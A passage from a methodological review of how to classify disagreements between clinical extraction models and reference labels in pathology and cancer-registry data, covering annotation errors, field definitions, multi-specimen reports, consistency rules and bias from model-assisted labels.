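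Annotators seem to overlook terms much more often than they mark terms that they shouldn't. Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*, trained small models to mark diseases, drugs and symptoms in clinical notes and research abstracts. Two medical students sorted about 170 mismatches between the models' output and the labels for each of the three tasks. The labels were wrong in 63% to 82% of cases where a model had marked something they lacked, but in only 2% to 21% of cases where they included something the model had not marked.

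A team that sorts only a sample of its mismatches should sample apparent false positives and false negatives separately. Otherwise the share of mismatches attributed to annotation errors will depend on whether the system tends to return too much or too little.

### Labels that the report does not support

Some labels, like the registry entries based on a mammogram, are true of the patient but have no basis in the text. When Hein and colleagues tried their system on 53 public breast cancer reports, nine marker results in the accompanying database were missing from the scanned reports. They left these nine out when they calculated agreement, which was 89%. Leaving them out is fair to the system, because no reader could have found them in the reports. But someone who needs a complete database still lacks those nine values, so the number left out is worth reporting alongside the accuracy.

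Before blaming the label, the reviewer should check what text the system received. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a hospital cancer registry on whether a lung cancer had spread, and attributed some mismatches to missing documentation. But the study's software had first shortened the notes. If a note contained any word from a list of cancer terms, the software kept only the sentences with those words. A sentence in such a note that described the spread in other words would have been removed before reaching the model, and any resulting mismatch would be the fault of the extraction process rather than the label or the model.

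Missing text also affects how evaluators should treat a system that declines to answer. Fuchs and colleagues gave their models five types of document from a limited period around each diagnosis. The better models sometimes returned no value, often explaining that there was not enough information, and the researchers counted these responses as wrong. Some of them may have been correct, given the documents. The problem is probably limited, because the researchers chose patients whose diagnosis and first treatment took place within one health system.

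The system's answer can likewise be true of the patient but wrong about the report. Hands and colleagues looked separately at reports that the Kentucky registry had linked to a known cancer case. Their classifier flagged 79% of those labelled non-reportable. They suggest that many of these reports come from patients in the middle of diagnosis or treatment but contain no new finding for the registry to record. If so, the classifier correctly recognised cancer patients but misclassified their reports.

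### Out-of-date labels

Some labels were correct when they were entered but do not match later notes. A registry's metastasis fields mainly describe the patient at diagnosis, while the notes also describe later spread. Balaji and colleagues therefore used only notes from within 30 days of the diagnosis date. They still could not rule out that doctors had found a metastasis within those 30 days without the registry entry being updated.

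Addenda cause the same problem in pathology. Hein and colleagues ran their finished system on 2,297 kidney tumour reports for which the hospital already had structured data. In 27 instances the system's answer differed from the stored value and a pathologist confirmed that the system was right. Some stored values were missing a result from an addendum, and others used an older name for the tumour.

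Coding rules also change over time. McPhaul and colleagues based their labels on the eighth edition of the main cancer staging manual, but their pancreatic cancer reports went back to 2009, before that edition existed. For an older report, an annotator who copies the pathologist's stage and one who recalculates it under the new rules could enter different but defensible values. Fuchs and colleagues avoided a similar problem by scoring grade only for diagnoses before 2018, when the instructions for that field changed.

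The reviewer needs the date of the entry and the edition of the rules it followed to recognise an out-of-date label. Without them, the label looks like an annotator's mistake, and the team may retrain its annotators instead of updating its database.

### Unclear field definitions

Sometimes the annotator and the system both follow the instructions and still give different values. Hein and colleagues call this a "schema issue" and treat it as a fault in the instructions. Most of their work went into finding and repairing such faults. They began with 152 varied reports, from which they wanted to extract 1,413 items: a diagnosis for each report, several facts about each specimen, and the results of laboratory tests on the tissue. In each of six cycles, they reviewed every mismatch from the last run of the system, corrected any wrong labels, rewrote unclear instructions and ran the system again.

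Their examples show how hard it is to define even a simple field. One specimen contained a kidney with cancer and a healthy adrenal gland, and they decided that the field for anatomical site should list both organs, not only the one with the tumour. Another specimen was a "peripancreatic mass", and they had to add a rule that tissue around the pancreas does not count as pancreas. Their pathologist also pointed out that "consistent with" expresses more certainty in a pathology report than in ordinary English, so they changed the instructions for that phrase.

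By the sixth round, the system made 14 major errors in the 1,413 items (1.0%), and the reviewers found no major annotation errors. Only 84.1% of the system's values matched the final labels exactly, so most of the mismatches were minor. For example, the system often wrote "diffusely" where the label had "diffuse". Which errors count as major depends on the purpose. The exact staining pattern of one protein can distinguish two types of kidney cancer, but a researcher studying a benign tumour that does not stain for the protein could ignore the pattern.

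The 1.0% rate is probably lower than it would be on new reports, because the team revised the instructions and the labels on the same 152 reports until few major errors remained. The team also had no independent second set of labels to measure agreement. Still, the process is a good way to write guidelines, and it gives a clear test for this kind of annotation error: the definition was at fault if a new rule would have prevented the mismatch.

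Definitions also matter for dates. Fuchs and colleagues used a standard that sets the date of diagnosis at the first diagnosis by a medical practitioner, even if no one has yet examined tissue under a microscope. A doctor may diagnose a tumour from a scan weeks before the biopsy, so a system that returns the biopsy date will be close but wrong by this standard. Their best models matched about 55% of registry dates exactly and about 85% to within 30 days. Differences over which event counts as the diagnosis or the start of treatment could explain part of that gap, though they did not check this.

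### What sorting does to a score

The lung cancer study shows how much reading the mismatches can change the interpretation of a score. Balaji and colleagues tested their models on 116 patients and sorted the mismatches of the best and worst models into four predefined categories. The best was MedGemma, a medical language model they prompted without further training, and the worst was GatorTron, a smaller clinical model they had trained on the registry's labels. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

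| | MedGemma | GatorTron |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 23 | 30 |
| Wrong registry label | 9 | 4 |
| Relevant text missing | 6 | 3 |
| Ambiguous text | 6 | 10 |
| Model failure | 2 | 13 |
| Measured accuracy | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy after correcting the wrong labels | 88% | 78% |
| Accuracy after also leaving out missing and ambiguous text | 98% | 87% |

MedGemma's accuracy is 80%, 88% or 98%, depending on how the evaluator counts 21 mismatches. The 98% figure is the least useful for a registry, which would have to deal with the ambiguous patients too. It also depends heavily on how many patients were classed as ambiguous, and a clearer rule could have reduced that number. For a separate set of radiology notes, the same researchers told annotators to record "suspicious" findings as negative unless something confirmed them. Under that rule, a model that answers "metastasis" to an unconfirmed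 suspicion is wrong.

All these corrected figures are upper limits, since the reviewers did not recheck the patients for whom the model's answer matched the registry's label. MedGemma's mismatches provide a partial check on GatorTron's figure. Both models were tested on the same 116 labels, and MedGemma's answers differed from nine wrong ones. GatorTron's differed from only four wrong labels, so they must have matched at least five of those nine, assuming that the reviewers sorted the mismatches consistently. Counting those five as errors lowers GatorTron's 78% to 73%, slightly below its original score. GatorTron was trained on data from the same registry, which probably explains why it repeated so many of the registry's mistakes.

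Fuchs and colleagues reported no review of the mismatches between their models and the registry, so no such breakdown exists for their much larger comparison. Their best models had F1 scores of around 0.8 for grade, stage and side of the body, which is lower than one would expect from good models on fields with fewer than ten possible values. Model failures could account for a large share of the missing 0.2, as with GatorTron's mismatches, or a small share, as with MedGemma's. The registry's trained staff and accreditation make a high rate of slips less likely, but they don't prevent mismatches caused by facts missing from the selected documents.

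### How the published schemes compare

The next table compares several schemes. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned about 300,000 hospital discharge summaries into tables and had three doctors check a sample against the original text.

| Study | Label wrong or unsupported | Text or instructions unclear | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | manual annotation error | schema issue | model error, major or minor |
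| *CONTEXT-PCa* | annotator error | source ambiguity | extraction error |
| Balaji and colleagues | incorrect registry label; missing clinical text | ambiguous text | incorrect prediction |
| Schwethelm and colleagues | no category | ambiguous | omission, fabrication, altered meaning, incorrect attribute, incorrect boundaries |
| McPhaul and colleagues | no category | ambiguous phrasing | terminology variation, temporal inconsistency, formatting |

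Hein and colleagues and the protocol for *CONTEXT-PCa* disagree about the middle column. Hein and colleagues treat unclear cases mainly as a problem to fix with better instructions. The protocol describes source ambiguity as a limit on the accuracy that any extraction method could reach, and attributes only extraction errors to the software.

Both views are right about some cases. A rule can settle whether "suspicious" counts as positive, but it cannot recover which specimen a laboratory test belongs to if the pathologist did not write it down. Five of the 152 kidney reports, all complex consultations on material from other hospitals, had this problem and kept producing mismatches through all six rounds of revision. Splitting the column in two, according to whether a rule could have settled the case, would be more informative.

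Schwethelm and colleagues have no category for wrong labels because their doctors compared the system's output directly with the source, without any earlier labels. In 13,744 judgments, the doctors recorded 231 omissions, 157 incorrect attributes, 42 altered meanings, 14 fabrications and 10 wrongly placed boundaries. Omissions and incorrect attributes made up 85% of the errors, and fabrications were rare.

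This design avoids annotation errors and finds mistakes that might appear in both a set of labels and the system's output. But the doctors saw the system's answer before forming their own view, which may have made them more lenient.

McPhaul and colleagues sorted the errors from a first run on 150 development reports by what in the text had caused them, then used these categories to rewrite the instructions. Average accuracy rose from 85.9% to 92.1%. They counted every mismatch as the system's error. That may have been reasonable, since a second annotator who could not see the first one's labels had agreed with all of them, though on only 33 reports.

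### How far to trust the sorting

Sorting mismatches into annotation errors and model failures is also annotation, and the people who do it can be wrong or biased. They often have an interest in the result. Hands and colleagues, for example, reviewed the samples of their own classifier's apparent errors themselves. A developer who finds a defensible reading of the system's answer may stop there, and each mismatch moved from "model failure" to "annotation error" or "ambiguous" makes the system look better.

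Even careful sorting raises the score if it covers only the mismatches. Hein and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.99 for six types of kidney tumour, counting 26 of the 27 confirmed corrections as correct answers (the other concerned metastasis). Scored against the hospital's original entries, the average would be about 0.93. Most of the difference comes from one rare tumour type, for which the system and the hospital data originally agreed on six cases and the pathologist confirmed four more. The pathologist was probably right about all of them, and 0.99 may well be closer to the truth than 0.93, but it is still an upper limit because only the mismatches were checked.

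Few studies measure whether two people would sort the same mismatches the same way. The best evidence comes from Schwethelm and colleagues, who had two doctors judge the same 50 cases for each section of the discharge summary. Agreement looks high, with Gwet's AC1 between 0.88 and 0.998. But nearly everything in this task is correct, so AC1 is a poor measure of agreement on the errors.

In the section on past medical history, the doctors marked about 5% of items as wrong, and pairs of doctors differed on 9.6% of the items that both had judged. Two reviewers who each reject 5% of items can differ on at most 10%, and only if they never reject the same item. Unless the double-read cases contained far more errors than the rest, the doctors hardly ever agreed on which items were wrong, even though AC1 for this section was 0.90.

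The doctors also differed on what "ambiguous" means. Of the 992 ambiguous judgments, 939 concerned lists of medication. When a note left out the strength of a drug, one doctor routinely chose "ambiguous" while others approved the extraction. The study left ambiguous items out of its accuracy figures, so hundreds of judgments were excluded because of one doctor's habit. The reported accuracy for medication at discharge was 97.2%, but it would have been about 74% if all the ambiguous items had counted as errors. The doctors agreed that the system had captured what was in the text, so 97.2% is probably the fairer figure.

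Annotators can agree reasonably well when the criteria are explicit. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven students inspected 400,000 scanned documents from a collection outside medicine and sorted label errors into three kinds: a wrong label, a document that fits no category, and a document that fits several. On a sample of 1,500 documents, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.74. The study counts unresolved documents separately from errors and correct labels, so readers can see how much the results depend on them.

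The bias towards the system is the easiest of these problems to reduce. In the *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol, a third clinically trained reviewer reads the source documents and records a value without seeing the system's output or the first two annotators' labels. The team classifies each discrepancy only afterwards. It is harder for a reviewer who has already recorded "suspicious" to decide that "positive" was a reasonable answer.

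The study has no results yet, and its protocol includes this review for only 50 patients, which may yield few discrepancies per field. The protocol also requires the software to supply a quotation for every value, which makes the relevant passage easy to find. The reviewer should see the quotations only after recording a value, because they reveal the system's answer.

A second person should independently sort at least a sample of the mismatches, as Vedula and colleagues arranged for 90 mismatches in each of their tasks. Agreement for each class is more useful than one overall figure, because two people may agree on most slips but on few ambiguous cases. If they often disagree about one class, the team can publish two scores, one counting the mismatches in that class as correct and the other counting them as model errors.

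The same reviewers should also read some of the matches, without knowing which cases are matches. In the lung cancer study, MedGemma and the registry agreed on 93 patients, few enough for reviewers to read them all. For larger sets, reviewers can read a random sample along with cases that consistency checks flag as likely errors.

Hein and colleagues checked the laboratory results for each kidney tumour against those pathologists expect for its type, and read the reports that did not match. Some mismatches were the system's mistakes. In others, the system had correctly copied an error in the report. One report gave the wrong staining pattern for two tumours, and the hospital issued a correction.

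## Reports with several findings, and findings with qualifiers

A pathology report can describe several tumours and qualify its findings about each, but a database row usually holds one value per field. The annotator and the system must each choose which finding to enter and which qualifying words to drop. If they choose differently, the result is a multi-label error or an attribute-qualification error, often because of how the field is defined.

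### Three diagnoses and one space

The invented breast report contains three diagnoses: invasive ductal carcinoma and ductal carcinoma in situ in the left breast, and atypical ductal hyperplasia in the right. The field for histological type holds only one value. Most annotators would enter the invasive cancer because it is the most dangerous, but the field's definition doesn't require this. An annotator who entered ductal carcinoma in situ would also have copied a correct diagnosis, and a system that returned the invasive cancer would then be marked wrong. The same problem arises with tumour size. Most of the reports in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* gave several sizes, so someone had to work out which one belonged in the database.

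A field that accepts a list avoids having to choose which finding to record, but the list may be incomplete. An annotator who stops reading after specimen A will leave out hyperplasia reported in a later specimen, and a system that correctly extracts it will look like it produced a false positive.

A system can also assign values to the wrong specimen. If it puts ductal carcinoma in situ under specimen C, every diagnosis in its answer comes from the report, but the database shows early cancer in a breast that has none. Hein and colleagues had this problem with laboratory tests. One report on two skin metastases gave a test result without specifying which of them the laboratory had tested. The system was instructed to file such results under a placeholder, "X", but it copied the result to both specimens, sometimes even after the team added a worked example to the prompt. In reports on material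 from other hospitals, the first hospital's specimen B could also become specimen A at the second.

### Scoring an incomplete list

Suppose the label lists all three diagnoses and the system returns only the two from the left breast. Exact match scores this answer 0. The Jaccard index divides the number of values the two lists share by the number of distinct values across them, giving 2/3, or 0.67. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.80. An evaluator could also treat each allowed value as a separate yes/no question. If the field allows 12 tumour types, the system is right about 11 of them and scores 0.92.

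The table adds three other answers. Lobular carcinoma in situ is a diagnosis that the report does not contain.

| System's answer | Exact match | Jaccard | F1 | Yes/no accuracy over 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive ductal, ductal in situ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Invasive ductal only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| All three, plus lobular in situ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Invasive ductal, ductal in situ, lobular in situ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

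For a single report, F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so F1 is higher than Jaccard unless both are 0 or both are 1. A paper that reports F1 will therefore show a higher score than one that reports Jaccard for the same answers. Yes/no accuracy gives the highest scores of the four measures, because it counts as correct every tumour type that is absent from both the reference labels and the extracted answer.

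None of the four scores depends on which diagnosis is missing. A system that found the hyperplasia and the in situ cancer but missed the invasive cancer would score the same as the one in the first row. The scores also don't depend on whether the system or the annotator left a diagnosis out. If the annotator had left out the hyperplasia and the system had returned all three diagnoses, Jaccard and F1 would again be 0.67 and 0.80.

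Scores for whole-report lists do not detect diagnoses paired with the wrong specimen. The answer that wrongly assigns ductal carcinoma in situ to the right breast has the correct three diagnoses, so it scores 1 on every measure. If the evaluator instead scores specimen-diagnosis pairs, two of the three pairs match, and Jaccard falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67.

### GPT-4 and the "worst" tumour

Sushil, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of large language model-based zero-shot inference*, tested several models on breast cancer reports from the University of California, San Francisco. They had 769 labelled reports and used 100 as the test set. Two oncology fellows labelled each test report, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. The preprint, *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models* (2024), has 13 categories of information, and the journal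 version has 12. GPT-4, which had no training on the labelled reports, reached a macro F1 of 0.83 in the preprint and 0.86 in the journal, against about 0.75 for the best trained model. Macro F1 gives every value of a field the same weight, however rare it is. Current models are much stronger, but the errors are still worth studying because the researchers traced many of them to reports with multiple samples and to the complexity of the task.

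One of GPT-4's errors matches the first row of the table above. The annotators listed three sites that the pathologist had examined: the left breast, the right breast and the right lymph nodes. GPT-4 left out the left breast, for an F1 of 0.80. The only specimen from the left side was benign skin, which the annotators counted as breast, as their guidelines required. On another report, the best trained model returned "others", "invasive lobular" and "no malignancy", but the label had only the first two. This answer also has an F1 of 0.80, even though "no malignancy" contradicts "invasive lobular".

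For most fields, the annotators had to choose the worst tumour in the report and describe that one. The guidelines call this choice subjective and suggest taking the larger tumour or the one with the higher grade, which does not help if the larger tumour has the lower grade. For lymph nodes, they instead added up the positive nodes from both sides of the body. If a patient has a grade 3 tumour with clean nodes on the right and a grade 2 tumour with two positive nodes on the left, the row will combine grade 3 with positive nodes, although neither tumour has both.

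The annotators had trouble in some of the same places as GPT-4. The reviewer found that common reasons for their disagreements were the choice of the worst sample and the use of information from the patient's history. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.85, but it was 0.79 for the list of sites examined and 0.77 for the margins of in situ cancer, compared with 0.97 for invasion of lymph or blood vessels. If trained oncologists and a model have difficulty with the same fields, the instructions are probably part of the cause.

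### Tests without the difficult reports

Some evaluators leave out reports with several specimens, as the evaluation on breast cancer reports from the British Generations Study did, which makes the test easier. Suppose a system gets 98% of fields right in reports with one specimen and 90% in reports with several, and 30% of reports have several. Its accuracy on all reports is 95.6%, but the published figure would be 98.0%. The labels also improve, because annotators find the excluded reports hard too. Leaving these reports out is harmless only if the software will never be used on them.

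A test can also be easy because it contains few difficult reports. In Mallick and Roy's data, 97.8% of reports described a single tumour, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about patients with two. They had also dropped 58 reports that stated fewer than five of the 25 fields.

The largest accuracy gap between easy and realistic material is in *Agent-Based Large Language Model System for Extracting Structured Data*, which tested seven models on synoptic breast cancer reports. Their accuracy was 93.8% to 99.0% on 864 short artificial cases, but 61.8% to 87.7% on 90 real reports with 6,651 annotated fields. Real reports differ from artificial ones in many ways, so it is unclear how much of this drop is due to multiple findings. But even in the artificial cases, the best model sometimes chose wrongly when several options were valid, according to the study's journal version.

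### Negation and certainty

Specimen C in the invented report has "no evidence of malignancy". A system that returns "malignant" has made an error by missing the negation, and an annotator who enters "malignant" has made a slip. When the pathologist hedges the negative and the form allows only "present" and "absent", the problem is the field definition. In one of Sushil and colleagues' reports, the pathologist wrote "no definite invasion" of blood or lymph vessels, and the label was "absent". Mallick and Roy allowed "indeterminate" for this field, and their database uses it for 44 of 1,113 reports.

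Positive findings can be just as uncertain. In another of Sushil and colleagues' reports, the pathologist described a duct at the edge of the removed tissue as suspicious for ductal carcinoma in situ, but could not be certain because of heat damage. Definite in situ cancer lay less than 1 mm from the edge. The annotators labelled the margin "positive", meaning that cancer touched the edge, while GPT-4 answered "less than 2 mm". Sushil and colleagues count this as a numerical inference error by GPT-4, but its answer fits what the pathologist was sure of. The guidelines define a positive margin without mentioning suspected cancer. The annotators labelled a similar report "positive" too, so they may have shared an unwritten rule.

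Balaji and colleagues used the opposite rule for suspected metastases, counting unconfirmed ones as negative. Either rule can work. Once the chosen rule is in both the guidelines and the prompt, any system output or annotation that breaks it is an error.

### Side and time

It is usually easy to tell whether the annotator or the system got the side wrong, because the report normally names the side of each specimen. In the invented report, specimen C comes from the right breast but shows atypical hyperplasia, which is not cancer. Entering "both" for the side of the cancer because of that specimen would be an error, whether the annotator or the system did it. The definition of side matters when a report mentions it for more than one purpose. Mallick and Roy specified that the side of a mouth cancer comes from the tumour specimen and not from the neck dissection, the operation that removes lymph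 nodes from the neck. One of their models still gave contradictory answers in 42 reports about which side the surgeon had operated on and which side's nodes the pathologist had examined.

Findings from a patient's history are harder to label, because they can be essential to the current diagnosis or irrelevant to it. The clinical history in one of Sushil and colleagues' reports mentioned a biopsy at another hospital that had shown high-grade ductal carcinoma. GPT-4 returned grade 3, but the label was "unknown". The paper lists this as an error of reporting from history, and GPT-4's prompt told it not to use the patient's history. But the annotators' guidelines told them to record a grade from another centre even if their own hospital had not confirmed it. By that rule, the label may well be wrong. The annotators and the model had different instructions, so the mismatch is poor evidence about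 the accuracy of either.

Telling a system to ignore history can also cause errors. When Hein and colleagues instructed theirs to focus on the current specimen and not on past medical history, it applied the instruction too literally and discarded context it needed. They changed the rule so that the system could use a known tumour type if the pathologist called the specimen consistent with it and the type still fitted. On the 2,297 kidney reports, the final system still missed clear cell carcinoma 32 times, 28 of them because it made too little use of the patient's history. It also reported 14 metastases that were not in the hospital's data, six of them because it had misread the history.

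### Degree

Many fields are categories based on a measurement, and researchers set the boundaries differently. A tumour 3 mm from the cut edge has a "close" margin in Mallick and Roy's study, where the limit is 5 mm, but a negative margin in Sushil and colleagues' study, where the limit is 2 mm. If the pathologist wrote only that the margin was clear, Sushil and colleagues' annotators recorded "2 mm or more", although the report gave no distance.

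Hormone receptor results have a similar boundary. In one report, only 1% of the cells stained for the progesterone receptor. GPT-4 answered "negative", but the label was "positive" because the guidelines counted any staining as positive. For the oestrogen receptor, annotators used a separate value, "low positive", for staining below 10%. The researchers later merged it with "positive" because it was rare, so their scores don't measure whether a model recognises weak staining. Hein and colleagues also found an apparent false positive in the public breast cancer reports that reflected a known clinical ambiguity about staining of 1% to 9%.

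Misapplying a boundary stated in the prompt is a system error, but if the prompt leaves the boundary out, the mismatch is a problem with the field definition. The loss of "focal" in the invented report is also a problem with the field definition. The field has no place for the word, so even a perfect annotator and a perfect system would lose it.

### Absent, not stated and not examined

A lymph node field may show no cancer because the pathologist examined nodes and found no cancer in them, because the report does not mention nodes, or because the surgeon removed no nodes. Only the first is evidence that the cancer has not spread.

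Systems often return a result when the pathology report doesn't give one. For a needle biopsy of benign chest tissue that included no lymph nodes, GPT-4 answered that 0 nodes contained cancer, where the label was "unknown". *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes an extraction tool that split long notes into chunks and returned negative results for chunks that contained nothing relevant. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) found that when a report did not state the lymph node category, pN, models often returned pN1 because the report contained Pn1, the code for invasion of nerves.

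Deciding whether a report states something is also harder than reading what it states. In *One state, many questions*, two language models separately extracted fields from 320 reports. They contradicted each other in only 8 of 1,100 pairs of values. In their remaining disagreements, one model gave a value and the other gave none. People have the same difficulty. Spaanderman and colleagues' annotators had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 when choosing "yes", "no" or "not specified" for whether a Dutch report described a soft-tissue tumour, although this measure is sensitive to rare values.

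The field definitions sometimes cause the confusion. Mallick and Roy's study treats silence differently from one field to the next:

| Field | Value if the report does not mention it |
|---|---|
| Invasion of nerves | not reported |
| Invasion of skin | not reported |
| Number of tumours | 1 |
| Masticator space (the region of the chewing muscles) | not resected |

Each choice is reasonable alone. A pathologist who saw one tumour has no reason to write that there was no second one. But "not resected" is a claim about the operation, and the surgeon may have removed some of the muscle without the pathologist mentioning it. Counting such operations from the database would give the wrong number, even if every label followed the rules.

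Merged values also change the statistics. The field for extranodal extension, in which cancer breaks out of a lymph node, is "no" both for patients whose cancer has stayed inside the positive nodes (those containing cancer) and for patients with no positive nodes. Extension is present in 239 of 1,113 reports (21%), but in 51% of the 467 reports with at least one positive node.

### The oral cancer study

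In a comparison published in November 2026, Mallick and Roy tested two generative models, which write out their answers, and two decision models, a type introduced two months earlier. For each question, a decision model picks an option from a fixed list and gives every option a probability, without writing any text.

| | Type | Field accuracy | Reports fully correct | Reports breaking a consistency rule |
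|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | generative, in the cloud | 98.6% | 73.3% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | generative, local | 91.8% | 5.7% | 66 |
| Tev1 4B | decision, local | 91.7% | 10.0% | 91 |
| Nimble 9B | decision, local | 86.2% | 1.8% | 112 |
| Reference labels | | | | 23 |

GLM had about 390 mismatches spread across 297 reports, so a typical imperfect report had only one wrong field. A registry could not tell from the output which field was wrong.

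The local models' errors followed patterns, and Tev1's clearest pattern was in the bone invasion field. The options included "not involved", for reports stating that the surgeon had removed bone and the tumour had not reached it, and "bone not resected", for specimens without bone. Tev1 never assigned "bone not resected" and labelled all 532 reports with no bone in the specimen "not involved". Its accuracy on this field was 50.3%.

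This error would badly distort research. The labels give a bone result for 567 patients, and the tumour had eroded or invaded the bone in 288 (51%) of them. Adding 532 patients whose bone nobody had examined as "not involved" would reduce the share to 26%.

Tev1 gave its answers on bone an average probability of 0.845. Judging by Mallick and Roy's own figures, a strict probability threshold would catch most errors of this kind, although they conclude that a threshold cannot catch them. Tev1 gave 60% of all its answers a probability of at least 0.95, and 98.9% of those were right. That leaves fewer than 200 errors above a 0.95 threshold across all 25 fields, so at least 340 of the 532 bone errors must have been below it. The drawback is that someone would have to review the other 40% of answers, and nearly every report would contain at least one.

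Other weaknesses had different causes. Tev1 found only 16 of the 33 involved margins, and it put 143 tumours that had grown more than 10 mm deep into the 5 to 10 mm range. The generative models did better on measurements because they copied the number and a program assigned the range. Qwen did worst on some fields that reports often left out. Nimble scored low partly because the test gave it all 25 questions at once. On a sample of 200 reports, its accuracy on the tumour's T category rose from 49% to 85% when it received two questions at a time.

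### Consistency rules

The last column of the table comes from Mallick and Roy's nine consistency rules. One rule is that a tumour over 40 mm cannot be pT1 or pT2. A program can apply such rules to the labels alone, without a second annotator or system output. If two fields in a record contradict each other, either at least one of them is wrong or the report contradicts itself. Someone needs to read only the flagged reports to find out which.

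Each of the 23 flagged records in the reference database broke exactly one rule. In six, the number of positive nodes did not fit the node status of the two sides of the neck. In five, the tumour was in category pT1 to pT3 although it had invaded bone, skin or the masticator space, which should have made it pT4. Flagging these records took very little work and was useful because a clinician and a pathologist had already checked the database against the reports.

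A broken rule does not show which field is wrong, or whether the database is wrong at all. Mallick and Roy's annotators and models copied the T category from the report instead of working it out, so if the pathologist made the mistake, a label that matches the report will break a rule. Mistakes in the reports may often be the cause. Of the 18 unexpected laboratory results that Hein and colleagues traced to their source, 13 were typing mistakes in the reports and five were errors by the system.

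Many wrong labels break no rule. None of the nine rules covers grade or nerve invasion, so an annotator could enter these at random without breaking one. Two errors can also agree with each other. For example, an annotator who misses a positive node may enter both a count of 0 and the node-negative category, pN0. A record copied entirely from the wrong patient would be consistent too. The rules also apply only when both values are present, and one rule applies only to the eighth edition of the staging manual, which just 407 of the reports named.

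The rules can also miss systematic errors. Tev1's 532 errors about bone broke no rule, because a tumour that has not reached the bone can have any T category. Nimble moved many tumours into categories Tx, T0 and Tis, which the tumour stage rules do not cover. The three local models each had roughly 2,300 to 3,800 mismatches with the labels, but only three or four reports broke a rule per 100 mismatches. The 23 flagged records are therefore a reason to look further, but they cannot be used to estimate how many labels are wrong.

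### Changing the form

Better-designed fields prevent many of these errors. If each specimen has its own row, nobody has to choose one specimen to represent the report. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) describes a working system that does this. A language model splits each report at its specimen headings and returns each specimen's letter, organ and diagnosis, with the diagnosis in the pathologist's own words. If parts of the report conflict, the final diagnosis takes priority, followed by addenda, comments and notes. Ranking addenda below the final diagnosis seems risky, because pathologists use addenda to correct diagnoses.

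Specimen A in the invented report has two diagnoses, so even one row per specimen is not enough. The next table has one row per finding and puts the qualifiers in separate fields.

| Specimen | Site | Finding | Status | Certainty | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left breast | invasive ductal carcinoma | present | definite | not stated |
| A | left breast | ductal carcinoma in situ | present | definite | focal |
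| B | left axillary node | metastatic carcinoma | present | suspected | not stated |
| C | right breast | atypical ductal hyperplasia | present | definite | not stated |
| C | right breast | malignancy | absent | definite | not applicable |

If a system now returns "definite" for the lymph node, the evaluator can count the finding as correct and the certainty as wrong. Hein and colleagues made a similar change for laboratory tests. They had tried to list every possible result, but the list became unmanageable, so they split each result into status, intensity, extent and pattern, each with a short vocabulary.

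Registries and researchers may still need one row per patient. A program can produce it from the longer table by using a written rule to choose the worst tumour, with the same rule applied to the labels and the system's answers. Annotators and models then don't have to make that choice, and anyone who prefers another rule can apply it without rereading the reports.

For structures that may not be in the specimen, Mallick and Roy suggest asking first whether the surgeon removed the structure and only then what state it was in. The question about bone would become two:

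1. Does the specimen include bone?
2. If so, does the report describe the bone as not involved, eroded or invaded, or not mention its state?

They have not tested this yet, and a model that never chose "bone not resected" might wrongly answer yes to the first question. But the error would then appear in its own field, where checking a few dozen reports would reveal it. The two questions also allow a new consistency rule, since a specimen without bone cannot have a bone result.

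## Reference labels made with the help of a model

Every test report needs reference labels, and in several recent studies a language model helped produce them. This saves annotators a lot of reading, but it can hide errors that the model shares with the systems being tested.

| How the team makes the labels | Errors that stay hidden | Systems that score too high |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts every value on which a model and a person agree | Mistakes that both made | That model, and any other system that repeats the mistakes |
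| Annotators correct a model's draft | Mistakes in the draft that the annotators leave in | The model that wrote the draft, and similar models |
| Models label the reports or judge the answers, and people check a sample | Mistakes that the models share, outside the sample | Systems trained on the labels, or related to the models that made them |

### Accepting what a model and a person agree on

*Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with a trained human annotator. The reports came from the Generations Study, which follows more than 113,000 British women to investigate the causes of breast cancer. The researchers used 28 reports to develop their prompts and 83 for the test. Each report had 51 fields, and the researchers dropped one value because its report described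 several specimens, which left 4,232 values in the test.

The reference labels were made by first comparing the annotator's values with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The two matched in 3,884 cases (91.8%), and these values became labels without any further check. A physician decided the other 348 after reading the report and seeing the two values in random order, without knowing which came from the model. The physician could also get help from a separate copy of GPT-4o, which was not given the source of the values either. The physician chose GPT-4o's value 184 times and the annotator's 154 times, and entered a different value 10 times.

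Two of the published scores follow directly from these counts:

- GPT-4o: (3,884 + 184)/4,232 = 96.1%
- Human annotator: (3,884 + 154)/4,232 = 95.4%

Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that played no part in making the labels, scored 94.7%.

GPT-4o and the annotator would each have scored at least 91.8% even if the physician had ruled against them in all 348 disputes. No other system had a guaranteed minimum score. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller version, scored 91.6%, which is below that minimum.

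The paper acknowledges that the labels are biased towards GPT-4o and the annotator, because any mistake they both made counts as correct. A small number of these mistakes could change the ranking. Llama 3.1 405B matched about 4,008 labels, 60 fewer than GPT-4o, and correcting a shared mistake that Llama avoided would narrow that gap by two. If 31 of the 3,884 unchecked labels (0.8%) were wrong and Llama had the right value for all of them, it would be the most accurate of the three models. The next table shows the effect if 39 of them (1%) were wrong.

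| | Published score | True accuracy if Llama avoided all 39 mistakes | True accuracy if Llama repeated all 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Human annotator | 95.4% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
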